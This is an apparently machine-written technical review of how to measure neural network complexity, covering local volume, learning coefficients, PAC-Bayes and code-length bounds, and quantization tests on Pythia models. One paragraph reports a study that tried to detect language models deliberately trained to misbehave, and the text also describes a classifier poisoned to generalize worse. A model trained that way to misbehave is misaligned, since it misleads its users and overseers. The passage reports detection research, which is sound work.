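Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by preconditioning: they sample the flatter directions more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid, the right correction would always give the exact volume. For large networks, they use the running average of squared gradients that the optimizer Adam already stores. On a network with 4,810 weights, this average and the diagonal of the Hessian both gave much larger volumes than plain sampling. The full Hessian of the KL divergence hardly helped, which surprised them.

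A larger estimate is better because the method almost never overestimates. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate exceeds the volume of the star domain by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. The estimate is therefore a reliable lower limit on the volume and, when expressed in bits, an upper limit on complexity, like a code length. But nobody knows how far this upper limit is above the true complexity, and the gap may differ between networks. Scherlis and Belrose report the plain estimates beside the preconditioned ones in case a preconditioner improves the estimate more for one network than for another.

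### Volumes of trained networks

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one as one in 10^(3.6×10^8). This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number takes fewer bits, so the estimate cannot be close to the length of the shortest description of the network. The sampling error explains part of the excess. The Gaussian prior may explain more, since it assigns very low probability to weights that have grown far beyond their initial size.

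The volume is defined at every checkpoint, and the estimates are more informative when we compare them across training. In Pythia 31M, the volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then kept falling smoothly. The plain and preconditioned estimates followed parallel paths. We would expect the volume to fall as a network keeps learning, but growing weights would also lower it under a fixed Gaussian prior, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

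To test whether volume detects overfitting, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by adding a term to its loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss but generalized worse. At the end of training, its volume was smaller than the clean network's, with or without preconditioning. The difference appeared both on ordinary held-out images and on clean training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically, so detecting it did not require the poisoned examples.

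For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the clean network's only at about step 30,000, when the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison images also diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison at first just slowed learning, so there was less learned behavior to specify. This agrees with the running example, where the volume measures how much a network has learned so far. A large volume at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't indicate that the network will generalize well after training.

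Later experiments at EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, were less encouraging. The experimenters first measured the volumes of random networks with different depths and weight scales. Earlier research had suggested that deeper networks with larger weights start out with more complex functions, but these networks did not have smaller volumes. The experimenters then trained networks on modular addition, and volume generally fell during training, as before. But networks with two different activation functions had similar volumes, even though one kind was more likely to grok, meaning that it generalized long after it had fitted its training examples.

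EleutherAI also tried to use volume to detect language models deliberately trained to misbehave, and to flag unusual inputs. On the first task, volume distinguished the models poorly, while randomly changing their internal activations worked well. On the second, treating inputs with a small volume as unusual scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance, and the best method scored 0.76. The group has no current plans to continue this research. These results remove some of the independent support for volume as a measure of complexity, but they do not show that it fails as one, since a misbehaving model need not be more complex than a well-behaved one.

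### A slope of half the parameter count

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the tolerance. On a log-log plot of volume against tolerance, the slope was close to n/2 for both Pythia 31M and the image classifiers, where n is the number of weights. For Pythia 31M, the exponent is therefore about 15 million. An exponent of n/2 would make these networks regular models, but Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs only in the hundreds for Pythia models.

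Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises because the KL divergence may be less singular than the training loss, and because the Gaussian prior smoothly cuts off the flat directions. Neither reason is enough in the two-weight network, where we measured the KL volume under a Gaussian prior and found an exponent of 1/2, while n/2 is 1. A transformer also has exactly flat directions. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues note that two weight matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product. The true exponent for a transformer must therefore be below n/2.

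The slope could be an artifact of the estimator. Along almost any straight line from the trained weights, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance at short distances. The radius r is then proportional to √ε, and rⁿ is proportional to ε^(n/2). This holds even if many directions are flat, because a random direction almost always has some component along the curved ones. If 500 of 1,000 directions are perfectly flat, the true exponent is 250, but a practical sample gives 500 until the radii are so long that the Gaussian prior cuts them off.

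The LLC sampler has the opposite bias, because a strong spring lowers the estimate. The true exponents of these models probably lie between the two sets of measurements, which differ by several orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower method that could settle the question. It would run the Langevin sampler at a series of temperatures and add up the results to obtain a volume, much as we can add up λ(ε) over successive halvings of the tolerance.

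### A bound on prediction error

A volume in bits is a description length, and *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves a theorem about prediction that uses it as one. (AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length.) In the theorem, a Bayesian learner sees N inputs one at a time and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. The learner starts with a prior over the weights of a network, makes each prediction by averaging over all possible weights, and updates the distribution whenever it sees a label.

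We measure the learner's loss in bits. If we multiply together the probabilities it gave to the N labels, Bayes' rule turns the product into a single average over the prior:

average over w of f(y₁|x₁, w) · … · f(y_N|x_N, w),

where f(y|x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the label y. The learner's total loss is −log₂ of this average.

Now choose any reference weights w*. Consider the region of weights whose log-probabilities, in bits, are within ε of those of w* for every possible input and label, and let V be its prior probability. Since every term in the average is positive, dropping the weights outside the region can only lower it. Inside the region, each of the N probabilities is at least 2^(−ε) times the one that w* gives. The average is therefore at least V·2^(−Nε) times the product of the probabilities from w*. Taking −log₂ gives

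total loss of the learner ≤ −log₂ V + N·ε + total loss of w*.

The first term is the number of bits needed to locate w* to within the tolerance. We can choose any w* and ε, and the best choice balances the three terms.

Suppose the two-weight network classifies inputs that are always −1 or 1, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−ab·x)), and the true product is again 1. With the standard normal prior and a tolerance of 0.01 bits, locating the stopped network's function, 0.25x, takes 6.4 bits, and locating the finished network's function, x, takes 8.6. The stopped network loses an extra 0.088 bits per label. After 10 labels, the bound on the learner's excess loss over the true source is 7.3 bits with the stopped network as the reference and 8.7 with the finished one. After 100 labels, the bounds are 16.2 and 9.6 bits. The stopped network is the better reference for up to about 25 labels,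 after which the finished network's greater accuracy outweighs the extra 2.2 bits needed to locate it.

The proof does not use gradients, so w* can be any checkpoint. It also doesn't assume that the inputs are independent or come from one source. The inequality holds for finite N and for each particular sequence of labels, not just on average over the labels the source might produce. The basic PAC-Bayes theorems need independent examples, and the free-energy expansion also needs a minimum and a large n.

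However, the theorem bounds the loss of the Bayesian learner and takes the loss of the network at w* as given, so it gives no guarantee about the loss of a stopped network. It does give the volume an exact meaning. Apart from the tolerance term, the volume determines the most that a Bayesian learner can lose compared with using w* from the start.

The region is also much smaller than the one that Scherlis and Belrose measure, because the match must hold for every input, not just on average. In the original two-weight network, with Gaussian outputs and unlimited inputs, any difference in slope produces an arbitrarily large difference in log-probability for some input. Only the exact slope qualifies, so the volume is zero and the bound is infinite. Bushnaq notes that we can require the match only for inputs we expect the learner to receive, which is why the classification example works.

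Scherlis and Belrose describe an alternative based on description length that avoids the worst case. If the predictor is the prior restricted to a region of volume V, the description length is −log₂ V plus the average loss inside the region. The volume can also be used in a PAC-Bayes bound, because the KL divergence from the restricted prior to the full prior is ln(1/V). For the region around 0.25x, this divergence is 1.9 nats.

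Bushnaq leaves open whether −log₂ V grows in proportion to −log₂ ε in real networks, as it does in singular learning theory, and whether a Langevin sampler could measure the rate. We can calculate this rate for the two-weight classifier. The worst-case difference in log-probability grows in proportion to the change in slope, while the KL divergence grows with its square. The volume is therefore proportional to ε, instead of to ε^(1/2) as it would be with the KL divergence. At the best tolerance, about 1.44/N, the number of bits grows like log₂ N, twice as fast as the ½·log₂ N in the free energy, because the match must hold on every input.

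### Does training favour large volumes?

Networks learn by gradient descent, not by averaging over a prior, so the bound would be more relevant to them if training tended to find functions in proportion to their volume. This is called the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose think its strictest version, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. Even for a quadratic loss, gradient descent without noise concentrates the weights in sharply curved directions much faster than in flat ones, which the posterior does not do. They consider a weaker version more plausible, where the volumes of whole low-loss regions determine how often training ends in each.

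They also show how the hypothesis depends on training time. The probability that training ends in a region equals the region's volume under the initialization distribution times a density factor that measures how much training has favoured the region. This factor is 1 at the start, so volume alone determines the probability. The factor moves away from 1 as training continues, so volume should predict best for networks that have hardly trained, although there is least to predict about them.

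Experiments on finished networks have given conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes one study that drew random weights until a network classified all its training examples correctly. These networks generalized worse than networks trained by gradient descent, but the training sets had at most 32 examples. Another study used more data and estimated how much of the weight space belongs to networks of each quality. It found that typical networks with low training loss often generalized as well as carefully trained ones.

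Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between. They used networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each −1 or 1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that steers away from kinds of network it has already visited. The advantage of gradient descent over a random network that fits the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. This reconciles the earlier studies and suggests that volume matters more with more data, at least up to 600 images.

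These comparisons concern networks that classify every training example correctly. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise uses only reference networks with zero training error when it measures the volume of good solutions at a fixed distance from a trained network. A network that stopped early usually makes training errors, so these experiments do not test whether gradient descent favours large volumes among the functions it passes through on the way to zero training error.

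## Theorems that join the learning coefficient to bounds and codes

A log-volume is a description length in Bushnaq's prediction theorem and a KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound. In both, we can choose the tolerance ε freely. If we set ε = 1/n, where n is the number of data points, the volume law turns −log V(ε) into λ·log n plus smaller terms, so the learning coefficient λ appears in the bound or the code. One recent theorem does this for PAC-Bayes bounds and another for codes. Both obtain λ from distributions that fit the data about as well as the model can, and a network stopped early does not fit the data that well.

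### A bound for the Gibbs posterior

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, by Chenyang Wang and Yun Yang, defines the excess loss K(w) as the population loss at w minus the lowest population loss in the model. K_n(w) is the same difference measured on the n training examples. The paper's Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior by exp(−βn·K_n(w)), where β is a constant, whereas the LLC sampler uses β = 1/log n.

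The proof combines two PAC-Bayes inequalities. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

K(Q) ≤ [K_n(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(βn)] / (1 − βC/2),

where C is a constant that depends on the noise and the model. The Gibbs posterior makes the right-hand side as small as possible. If we put it on the left, we may therefore put any other distribution on the right. The right-hand side still depends on the training data through K_n, and a reverse inequality removes that dependence. For a distribution Q′ chosen without looking at the data,

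K_n(Q′) ≤ (1 + βC/2)·K(Q′) + (KL(Q′‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(βn).

Wang and Yang substitute this into the first inequality and take Q′ to be a Gibbs posterior built from the population loss. All the terms then collapse into one integral:

average of K under the Gibbs posterior ≤ 2/((1 − βC/2)·βn) · [ln(1/Z) + ln(2/δ)],

where Z is the prior average of exp(−½(1 + βC/2)·βn·K(w)). As in the free-energy expansion, Z behaves like the volume V(1/n), so

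ln(1/Z) = λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a constant,

and the excess loss of the Gibbs posterior therefore falls at the rate λ·log n/n.

### How the integral yields λ

Watanabe evaluates Z by changing coordinates so that the excess loss becomes a product of powers, such as u1²·u2⁴, times a factor that is never zero. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that such coordinates exist around any minimum of an analytic loss, although we may need several overlapping sets of them. The change of coordinates also stretches volume by a factor that is also a product of powers. For a coordinate u that enters the loss as u^(2k) and the stretching factor as u^h, the integral of exp(−n·u^(2k))·u^h shrinks like n^(−(h+1)/(2k)). The smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all the coordinates is λ, and m is the number of coordinates in one set that share it.

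For the two-weight network, it is enough to replace b with u = ab − 1 and keep a. The excess loss becomes u²/2, and the stretching factor is 1/a, which is finite and nonzero near a = 1. So k = 1 and h = 0, which gives λ = 1/2. For the loss w1² + w2², substituting w1 = r and w2 = r·s gives a loss of r²(1 + s²) and a stretching factor of r. So k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = 1, in agreement with the area of the disc.

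*Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) gives the general range 0 < λ ≤ d/2. Wang and Yang can therefore use d/2 when λ is unknown, though for a large network the resulting bound grows with the number of weights.

### The condition behind the fast rate

The constant C comes from a Bernstein-type condition, which limits how noisy the comparison with the best network may be. Let k(w) be the excess loss on a single random example, so that K(w) is its average. For small positive and negative β, the condition requires

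average of exp(β·(k(w) − K(w))) ≤ exp(β²·C·K(w)/2).

In particular, the variance of k(w) is at most C times its mean, so the closer a network is to the best one, the less the comparison between them fluctuates. The reverse inequality is possible because the limit holds for both signs of β.

Let the input x in the two-weight network be −1 or 1 with equal probability. The excess loss on one example is then (ab − 1)²/2 minus the noise times (ab − 1)x. Its variance is (ab − 1)², twice its mean, so the condition holds with C = 2 for every β. The average excess loss over 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.024 for the stopped network and 0.0014 for a network with K = 0.001.

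The condition can fail when several different functions tie for best. Suppose a model contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the true slope is 0. Both slopes have the same population loss, so the mean difference in loss is zero. But one of them usually fits any given example better, so the variance of the difference is positive and no C is large enough.

The condition restricts the source and the model, and does not depend on where training stopped. Wang and Yang verify it for squared error when the noise has thin tails, the predictions are bounded, and the comparison function is the true average of y given x. For logistic loss they verify it only for functions close to the true one, and an underfit classifier may not be close enough.

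### What the bound gives on the example

With C = 2 and β = 1/2, the factor in front of the brackets is 8/n. The table uses a standard normal prior on each weight and δ = 0.05. The last column is the Gibbs posterior's actual average excess loss, about 1.5/n.

| Examples | ln(1/Z) | Upper bound on average excess loss | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 0.062 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 5.21 | 0.0071 | 0.00015 |
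| 100,000 | 6.36 | 0.00080 | 0.000015 |

Each tenfold increase in data adds 1.15, or ½·ln 10, to ln(1/Z) in the second column, which matches λ = 1/2. A hundredfold increase lowers the bound by a factor of 77, whereas a 1/√n rate would lower it by only a factor of 10. The bound is still 40 to 50 times too high, and this is a favourable case. For predictions between −1 and 1 and unit noise, the paper's general formula gives C = 36, which makes the factor in the bound at least 144/n. With 1,000 examples, the terms λ·log n and ln(2/δ) alone then contribute 1.0 to the bound on excess squared error, while the stopped network's excess squared error is 0.56.

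The stopped network has an excess loss of 0.281, above every bound in the table. This does not contradict the theorem, which bounds an average over the Gibbs posterior. With 1,000 examples, the posterior density at the stopped network's weights, (0.5, 0.5), is about e^(−140) times the density at weights that fit the data, so this network has practically no effect on the average.

The first of the two inequalities applies to a posterior centred on the stopped weights. With widths of 0.1, the KL divergence is 3.87 nats and the average excess loss is 0.284. If we choose β = 0.13 in advance and assume that the training and population excess agree, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.39. This bound is valid for a randomized version of the stopped network, but it depends on the KL divergence rather than on λ. The learning coefficient enters only when we replace that posterior with the best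 one. An engineer could not evaluate the inequality anyway, because K_n is defined relative to the best weights in the model, which nobody knows.

### The constant beside λ

Wang and Yang call their result non-asymptotic because it holds at every n, but the constant next to λ·log n can be large. They work through the case of matrix completion, which fills in missing entries of a table by writing the table as a product of two thin matrices. The two-weight network is the smallest case, with a 1-by-1 table.

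For a table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns, thin matrices of width 10, and a true table of rank 2, the formula gives λ = 1,090. A regular model with the same 10,200 parameters has λ = 5,100. With a million observations, λ·log n is about 15,000. However, the constant contains a term of the order of the squared width times the sum of the two side lengths, multiplied by a logarithm. Before the logarithm, that product is 102,000 here. The paper does not give the exact factor on this term. Unless that factor is small, the term outweighs the reduction from the lower λ at any realistic amount of data.

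For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang combine their theorem with an earlier result that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If a network with 10 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output suffices, λ is at most 300.5, however much larger the trained network is. The resulting bound requires a realizable source, and its constant may again depend on the size of the larger network.

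### A code that prices distributions by volume

Urdshals and colleagues prove a parallel result for codes. A two-part code sends a data set by first naming a probability distribution and then sending the data in the code best suited to that distribution, in which an outcome with probability p takes log(1/p) nats. The redundancy is the extra length compared with a sender and receiver who both knew the true source. For any realizable source and independent data, some two-part code has redundancy

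λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows.

The sender and receiver first agree on a finite grid of distributions from the model, dense enough that every distribution in the model has a KL divergence of at most ε from some grid point. They then give each grid point a name whose length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight-space volume to the volume of weights whose distributions lie within ε of that point. A distribution that many weights produce therefore gets a short name. The sender finds the maximum-likelihood distribution in the model, sends the name of the nearest grid point, and then sends the data in the code for that grid point.

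The tolerance ε should shrink like 1/n. The maximum-likelihood fit is about 1/n away from the source, so a finer grid lengthens the name without shortening the data part. A coarser grid can lengthen the data part by more than it shortens the name. For example, multiplying ε by 100 divides the number of names by about 100^λ, which shortens the name by about 4.6·λ nats, but it can add 99 nats to the data part.

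In the two-weight network with 1,000 examples and ε = 1/n, a grid point covers slopes within 0.045 on either side. Under the standard normal prior, naming the slope 1 takes 4.4 nats. Rounding the fitted slope to the grid costs at most 1 more nat. With 10,000 examples the name takes 5.6 nats, and the increase is again ½·ln 10. (The proof covers only outcomes from a finite set, which Urdshals and colleagues describe as a simplification, and Gaussian outputs are not finite. The arithmetic is the same.)

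### Where the proof needs a finished network

Suppose the sender names the stopped network's function, 0.25x, instead of the maximum-likelihood fit. This name takes 3.1 nats, 1.3 fewer than the name of the maximum-likelihood fit. But each example then takes 0.281 extra nats to encode, which outweighs that saving within five examples. The redundancy is about 284 nats at 1,000 examples and grows in proportion to n. The table follows the proof step by step.

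| Step in the proof | What it uses | With a network stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Name each grid point by its volume | Finite outcomes, all with probability above a fixed floor | Still works |
| The chosen grid point is within about 1/n of the source | Realizable source, independent data, maximum-likelihood fit | Fails, since the distance stays at 0.281 |
| Measured and expected excess length differ by O(1) | Independent data, grid point within about 1/n of the source | Fails, since the difference grows like √n |
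| The volume around the grid point matches the volume around the source | Grid point within about 1/n of the source | Fails, since the volume describes the network's own function |

The first row still holds, and it is again the local volume. The 1.3-nat difference in length between the names of 0.25x and x is part of the bounded term, whose value the theorem does not specify.

An unrealizable source also adds a term proportional to n. For y = x + 0.5(x² − 1) + noise, even the best two-weight network has an excess loss of 0.25 nats per example. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) states Watanabe's expansion under the same restriction, that the data come from a distribution inside the model. Urdshals and colleagues cite a later result in which Watanabe relaxes this restriction, but their proof of the second row needs the realizable version.

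The proof assumes independent examples, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for text. They suggest treating each full context window as a single example. Pythia's windows have 2,048 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^9,600 possible windows, so the floor on probabilities must be below one in 10^9,600. The proof compares volumes around two nearby distributions, and because that comparison depends on the floor, the proof applies only when n is far above 10^9,600. The formula may well hold at much smaller n, but the proof does not show this for language models of any practical size.

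### From codes for data to codes for weights

The theorem concerns the cost of sending data. To reach the compression of networks, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. Rounding weights to a grid of spacing h places each network in a cell of volume about h^d, for d weights. If the cell's volume may not exceed V(ε), the number of bits needed per weight is

log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε),

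where n_q is the number of levels to which each weight may be rounded.

They acknowledge that comparing volumes is a stand-in for requiring the whole cell to lie inside the region. In the two-weight network at ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal strip inside a disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 1) has an area of 0.004, equal to that of a square with sides of 0.063. But the strip is only 0.02 wide, so that square does not fit. Since the width shrinks like √ε, each weight needs another ½ bit each time ε halves, but the formula gives only ¼. Rounding acts on each weight separately, so it does not benefit from a flat direction that runs diagonally across the weights.

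### The Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues compared the two quantities at the Pythia checkpoints whose LLCs they had estimated. They left out checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable. For each checkpoint, they limited the weights to a range chosen to keep the loss low, then rounded them to n_q evenly spaced levels. The critical n_q is the smallest number of levels at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats. They picked 0.5 because the loss curves bend there, and other tolerances gave similar curves.

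The critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC, and the relationship was close to linear for each model over a large part of training (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits exclude some checkpoints, shown as faint points in the plots, and the rounding method failed at step 90,000 for the 14M and 70M models. The linear fits were worse when the range simply extended to the largest weight.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. Urdshals and colleagues factorized weight matrices in some layers and dropped the smallest components. The share of parameters needed to stay within the tolerance mostly rose with the LLC, but in the 6.9B model it levelled off late in training. Models with higher LLC estimates tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for all weights, perhaps because the weights change in size during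 training. Removing random attention heads and retraining for 1,000 steps gave curves too jagged to compare with the LLC.

### What the straight lines can support

The formula predicts that log₂ n_q is linear in λ. Urdshals and colleagues fitted a straight line to n_q itself, although they describe that line as what the formula leads one to expect. A high R² doesn't show which of the two quantities is linear. Even if log₂ n_q were exactly linear in the LLC, a straight line fitted to n_q would have an R² of about 0.99 when n_q doubles over the fitted range, and about 0.97 when it quadruples.

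The predictions and measurements disagree much more in size than in shape. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so under the formula λ must rise by d for each additional bit per weight, which is 14 million for the smallest model and 6.9 billion for the largest. The LLC estimates were only in the hundreds, and a rise of 100 would change the 14M model's bits per weight by less than 0.00001. The experiment therefore shows that two measured quantities move together, but it does not confirm the formula.

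The critical n_q and the LLC also both rise with training time. Urdshals and colleagues note that plots of the critical n_q against the training step look much like their plots against the LLC, and attribute this to the LLC's own rise with the step. Any two quantities that rise steadily through a run will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Ji and colleagues tested for this on Pythia-1B. Across checkpoints, the trace of a component's Fisher matrix had a typical rank correlation of 0.59 with the effect of removing that component. After they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the correlation fell to 0.15. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints still correlated at 0.51, so part of the link remained. Urdshals and colleagues report no such control. Comparing changes between checkpoints, or different runs at the same step, would be a stronger test of the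 link between the critical n_q and the LLC.

Curvature could explain the shared rise. Rounding to a grid of spacing h shifts each weight by a nearly random amount, and near a minimum this raises the loss by about h²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. At the sampler settings used for Pythia, an ideal LLC estimate is about one-twentieth of the same trace, provided most curvatures are well below 10. The loss increase and the estimate would then both rise with the trace even if λ never changed. The critical n_q would grow like the square root of the estimate, which also looks nearly straight over a short range. These quadratic formulas are rough at a tolerance as large as 0.5 nats.

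Ji and colleagues use a one-weight network to show that curvature can change while the learning coefficient λ stays fixed. The network outputs s·θ plus unit noise, with θ = 1. Its curvature is s², but λ is 1/2 for every s. The weight needs a grid ten times as fine at s = 10 as at s = 1, and this difference affects the critical n_q but not λ.

The Pythia result is still evidence that the estimates carry information about the network and are not sampling noise, partly because rounding does not involve the sampler. Comparisons between models are less reliable, since the sampler's step size fell from 0.001 for the 14M model to 0.000003 for the 6.9B model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found that estimates for one trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's settings changed.

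### Learning rate as a common cause

Other groups had already found that rounding a language model's weights does more damage the longer the model has trained. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) fitted a formula in which this damage grows as a power of the number of training tokens, shrinks as a power of the model's size, and falls exponentially with the number of bits. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and observed that early checkpoints, whose weights still change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, tolerate changes to their weights better. These results agree with the Pythia experiment and fit the idea that a network stores more as it learns.

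Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trace most of this effect to the learning rate instead. They measured rounding error at hundreds of checkpoints from open models. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, trained for about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. After an early rise, its rounding error stayed roughly level and jumped only when the learning rate fell at the end. They also trained a 160-million-weight model in separate runs of about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, and the error was about the same in every run once the learning rate had dropped. The trace of the Hessian also stayed level under a constant learning rate and rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

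Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls gradually over the whole run and rounding error rises gradually. Pythia used such a schedule, so we cannot use its checkpoints to separate the effect of what the network had learned from the effect of the falling learning rate. The constant-rate phase of SmolLM3 doesn't allow this either, because validation loss also stayed roughly level and fell again only when the learning rate did. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues come closer with two of their own runs, which had peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003. At a similar validation loss, the run with the higher rate lost less from rounding. A similar comparison of LLC estimates would show whether they also depend on the learning rate. By the rounding test, a network stopped before its learning rate drops may look simpler than a finished one partly because its steps were still large.

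## Cases that separate the measures

Nobody knows how complex a Pythia checkpoint really is, so we cannot use such models to check whether a measure is right. Smaller cases are more useful because we can work out in advance what a sensible measure should give. The table shows the running example's results at the settings used earlier, with a column for a network that has barely started training.

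| Measure | (0.1, 0.1), computes 0.01x | (0.5, 0.5), computes 0.25x | (5, 0.05), computes 0.25x | (1, 1), computes x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.5 |
| Sampler's estimate, strong spring | −0.08 | −0.85 | −7.4 | 0.08 |
| PAC-Bayes KL, posterior width 0.1 (nats) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 4.6 |
| Code length, shorter of the two grids (bits) | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
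| Trace of the Hessian | 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 | 2 |
| Average adaptive sharpness, 10% noise | 0.000001 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.010 |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Hessian count, α = 0.1 | 2.02 | 2.55 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Fisher count, α = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Local volume, ε = 0.01 (bits) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Only adaptive sharpness, the Fisher–Rao norm and the local volume give the two versions of 0.25x the same value. All three also rise from the start of training to the end. In this example they track how far the slope has moved from zero, which is a reasonable measure of how much the network has learned. Their rise does not mean that x is a more complicated function than 0.25x, since the instruction "multiply by 1" is no longer than "multiply by 0.25".

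### Random weights before any training

An untrained network with a million weights, all drawn from a standard normal distribution, has learned nothing, so a measure of what it learned from the data should be zero.

An untrained network's million random weights take 32 million bits to store as 32-bit numbers, but a decoder that includes the random number generator can reproduce them from a 32-bit seed. The PAC-Bayes complexity term similarly depends on the choice of posterior. It is zero if the posterior equals the prior, but about 2.3 nats per weight, or 2.3 million nats in total, if the posterior has width 0.1 around these particular weights. All of these values are correct, but the large ones measure the information needed to specify these weights directly, while the zero measures what the data contributed.

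The seed example shows that an upper bound can be far above the true value. A computer can search all of the roughly 4 billion possible 32-bit seeds. With a 128-bit seed, the short description still exists, but nobody could find it without the seed.

The same trick works early in training. If we can repeat a run exactly, we can describe a checkpoint by the training program, the seed and the text read so far. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights and tokens of 17 bits each, this description is shorter than the weight file until the run has read about 7.5 billion tokens. The description is too long to give a useful bound on the generalization gap, but its length is still a valid upper bound on how much information an early checkpoint contains.

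The local volume does not account for short descriptions of the weights, such as a random seed. Consider a linear model with 1,000 independent inputs of variance 1, unit noise and a standard normal prior on each weight. At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, specifying the function of a typical random draw takes about 7,800 bits. Specifying the function that always outputs zero takes about 7,100 bits, although a one-line program computes it. All 1,000 weights have to be close to zero, and the prior gives no extra probability to that combination.

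### Weights that drift while the function stays the same

The two middle columns of the table are one instance of this case, and most of the measures fail it.

In larger networks, drift can come from weight decay, which keeps shrinking weights that have no effect on the output, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank. If 1,000 such weights each move by 0.1, the prior has width 0.1 around the starting weights, and we centre the posterior on the final weights, the drift adds 500 nats. With 55,000 examples, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.07. But we can instead centre the posterior on the starting values of those weights, which adds no nats and leaves the predictions the same. For a code or a PAC-Bayes bound, then, dealing with drift means finding the equivalent weights that add the fewest nats. The volume avoids this problem in principle, since it counts every equivalent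 setting, but the straight-line sampling that Scherlis and Belrose use reintroduces it.

### Halfway through memorizing random labels

Suppose the training set has 1,000 inputs, each a string of 100 random bits, with "yes" or "no" labels chosen by coin flip. An idealized network has memorized 500 of the input-label pairs and gives both answers a probability of ½ on every other input. If the loss is the probability given to the wrong answer, the network's training loss is 0.25 and its population loss is 0.5. A sensible measure should rate its complexity between that of the untrained network and that of a network that has memorized all 1,000 pairs.

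A code that lists the stored pairs uses 101 bits per pair, for a total of 50,500 bits halfway and 101,000 at the end. The Occam bound is vacuous at both points.

Measures based on curvature are less dependable. Under logistic loss, the curvature with respect to the network's output is 0.25 for an example the network is undecided about and about 0.01 for one it has learned with 99% confidence. If the network has learned half of the data, and its outputs respond equally strongly to the weights on both kinds of example, the unlearned half contributes about 96% of the Fisher matrix's trace. The trace could then fall as the network memorizes more examples. The sharp memorizing networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained had all fitted every label, so those results do not cover a network stopped before that point.

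The volume depends on which inputs we use to compare outputs. On fresh inputs, the half-finished memorizer almost never meets a stored string, so it is indistinguishable from a network that always answers ½, and it looks as simple as that network. Its stored content shows up only if the comparison includes the training inputs. (In the poisoned image classifier, which had to do more than store labels, the difference eventually appeared on ordinary held-out images too.)

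The learning coefficient is undefined here, and the sampler would mix the curvature with the slope that the unlearned examples create.

### Equal training loss, different content

In another case, the labels follow a rule that takes 50 bits to write down. One network has again stored 500 pairs. Another has partly learned the rule and gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.75 on every input. Both have a training loss of 0.25, but on new inputs the first has a loss of 0.5 and the second has a loss of 0.25.

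With a code that encodes the rule in 50 bits, the Occam bound on the second network's loss is 0.39, while the bound for the memorizer is vacuous. The bound correctly separates the two networks, but only because someone wrote a code in which the rule is short. If we instead store both networks as files with the same number of weights, the code lengths are equal and the bound cannot separate them. A test on held-out data separates them without any measure of complexity.

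A network that has learned a general rule can be more complex than one that has memorized its data. If the rule took a million bits, as a good model of English might, the network that had learned it would contain more information than the one with 500 stored pairs. Sharpness also depends on the function a network learns. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce standard test functions of two variables, networks trained on different functions differed in sharpness even at matched final losses.

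### From a low number to a simple function

People who measure complexity often want to conclude that a network learned something simple. The argument needs four premises:

1. The measure exists for this network, and its value is low.
2. The value is low because of the network, and not because of the prior, code or tolerance that someone chose.
3. A low value for the weights implies a low value for the function they compute.
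4. A function with a low value is simple in the ordinary sense, with a short rule and little stored content.

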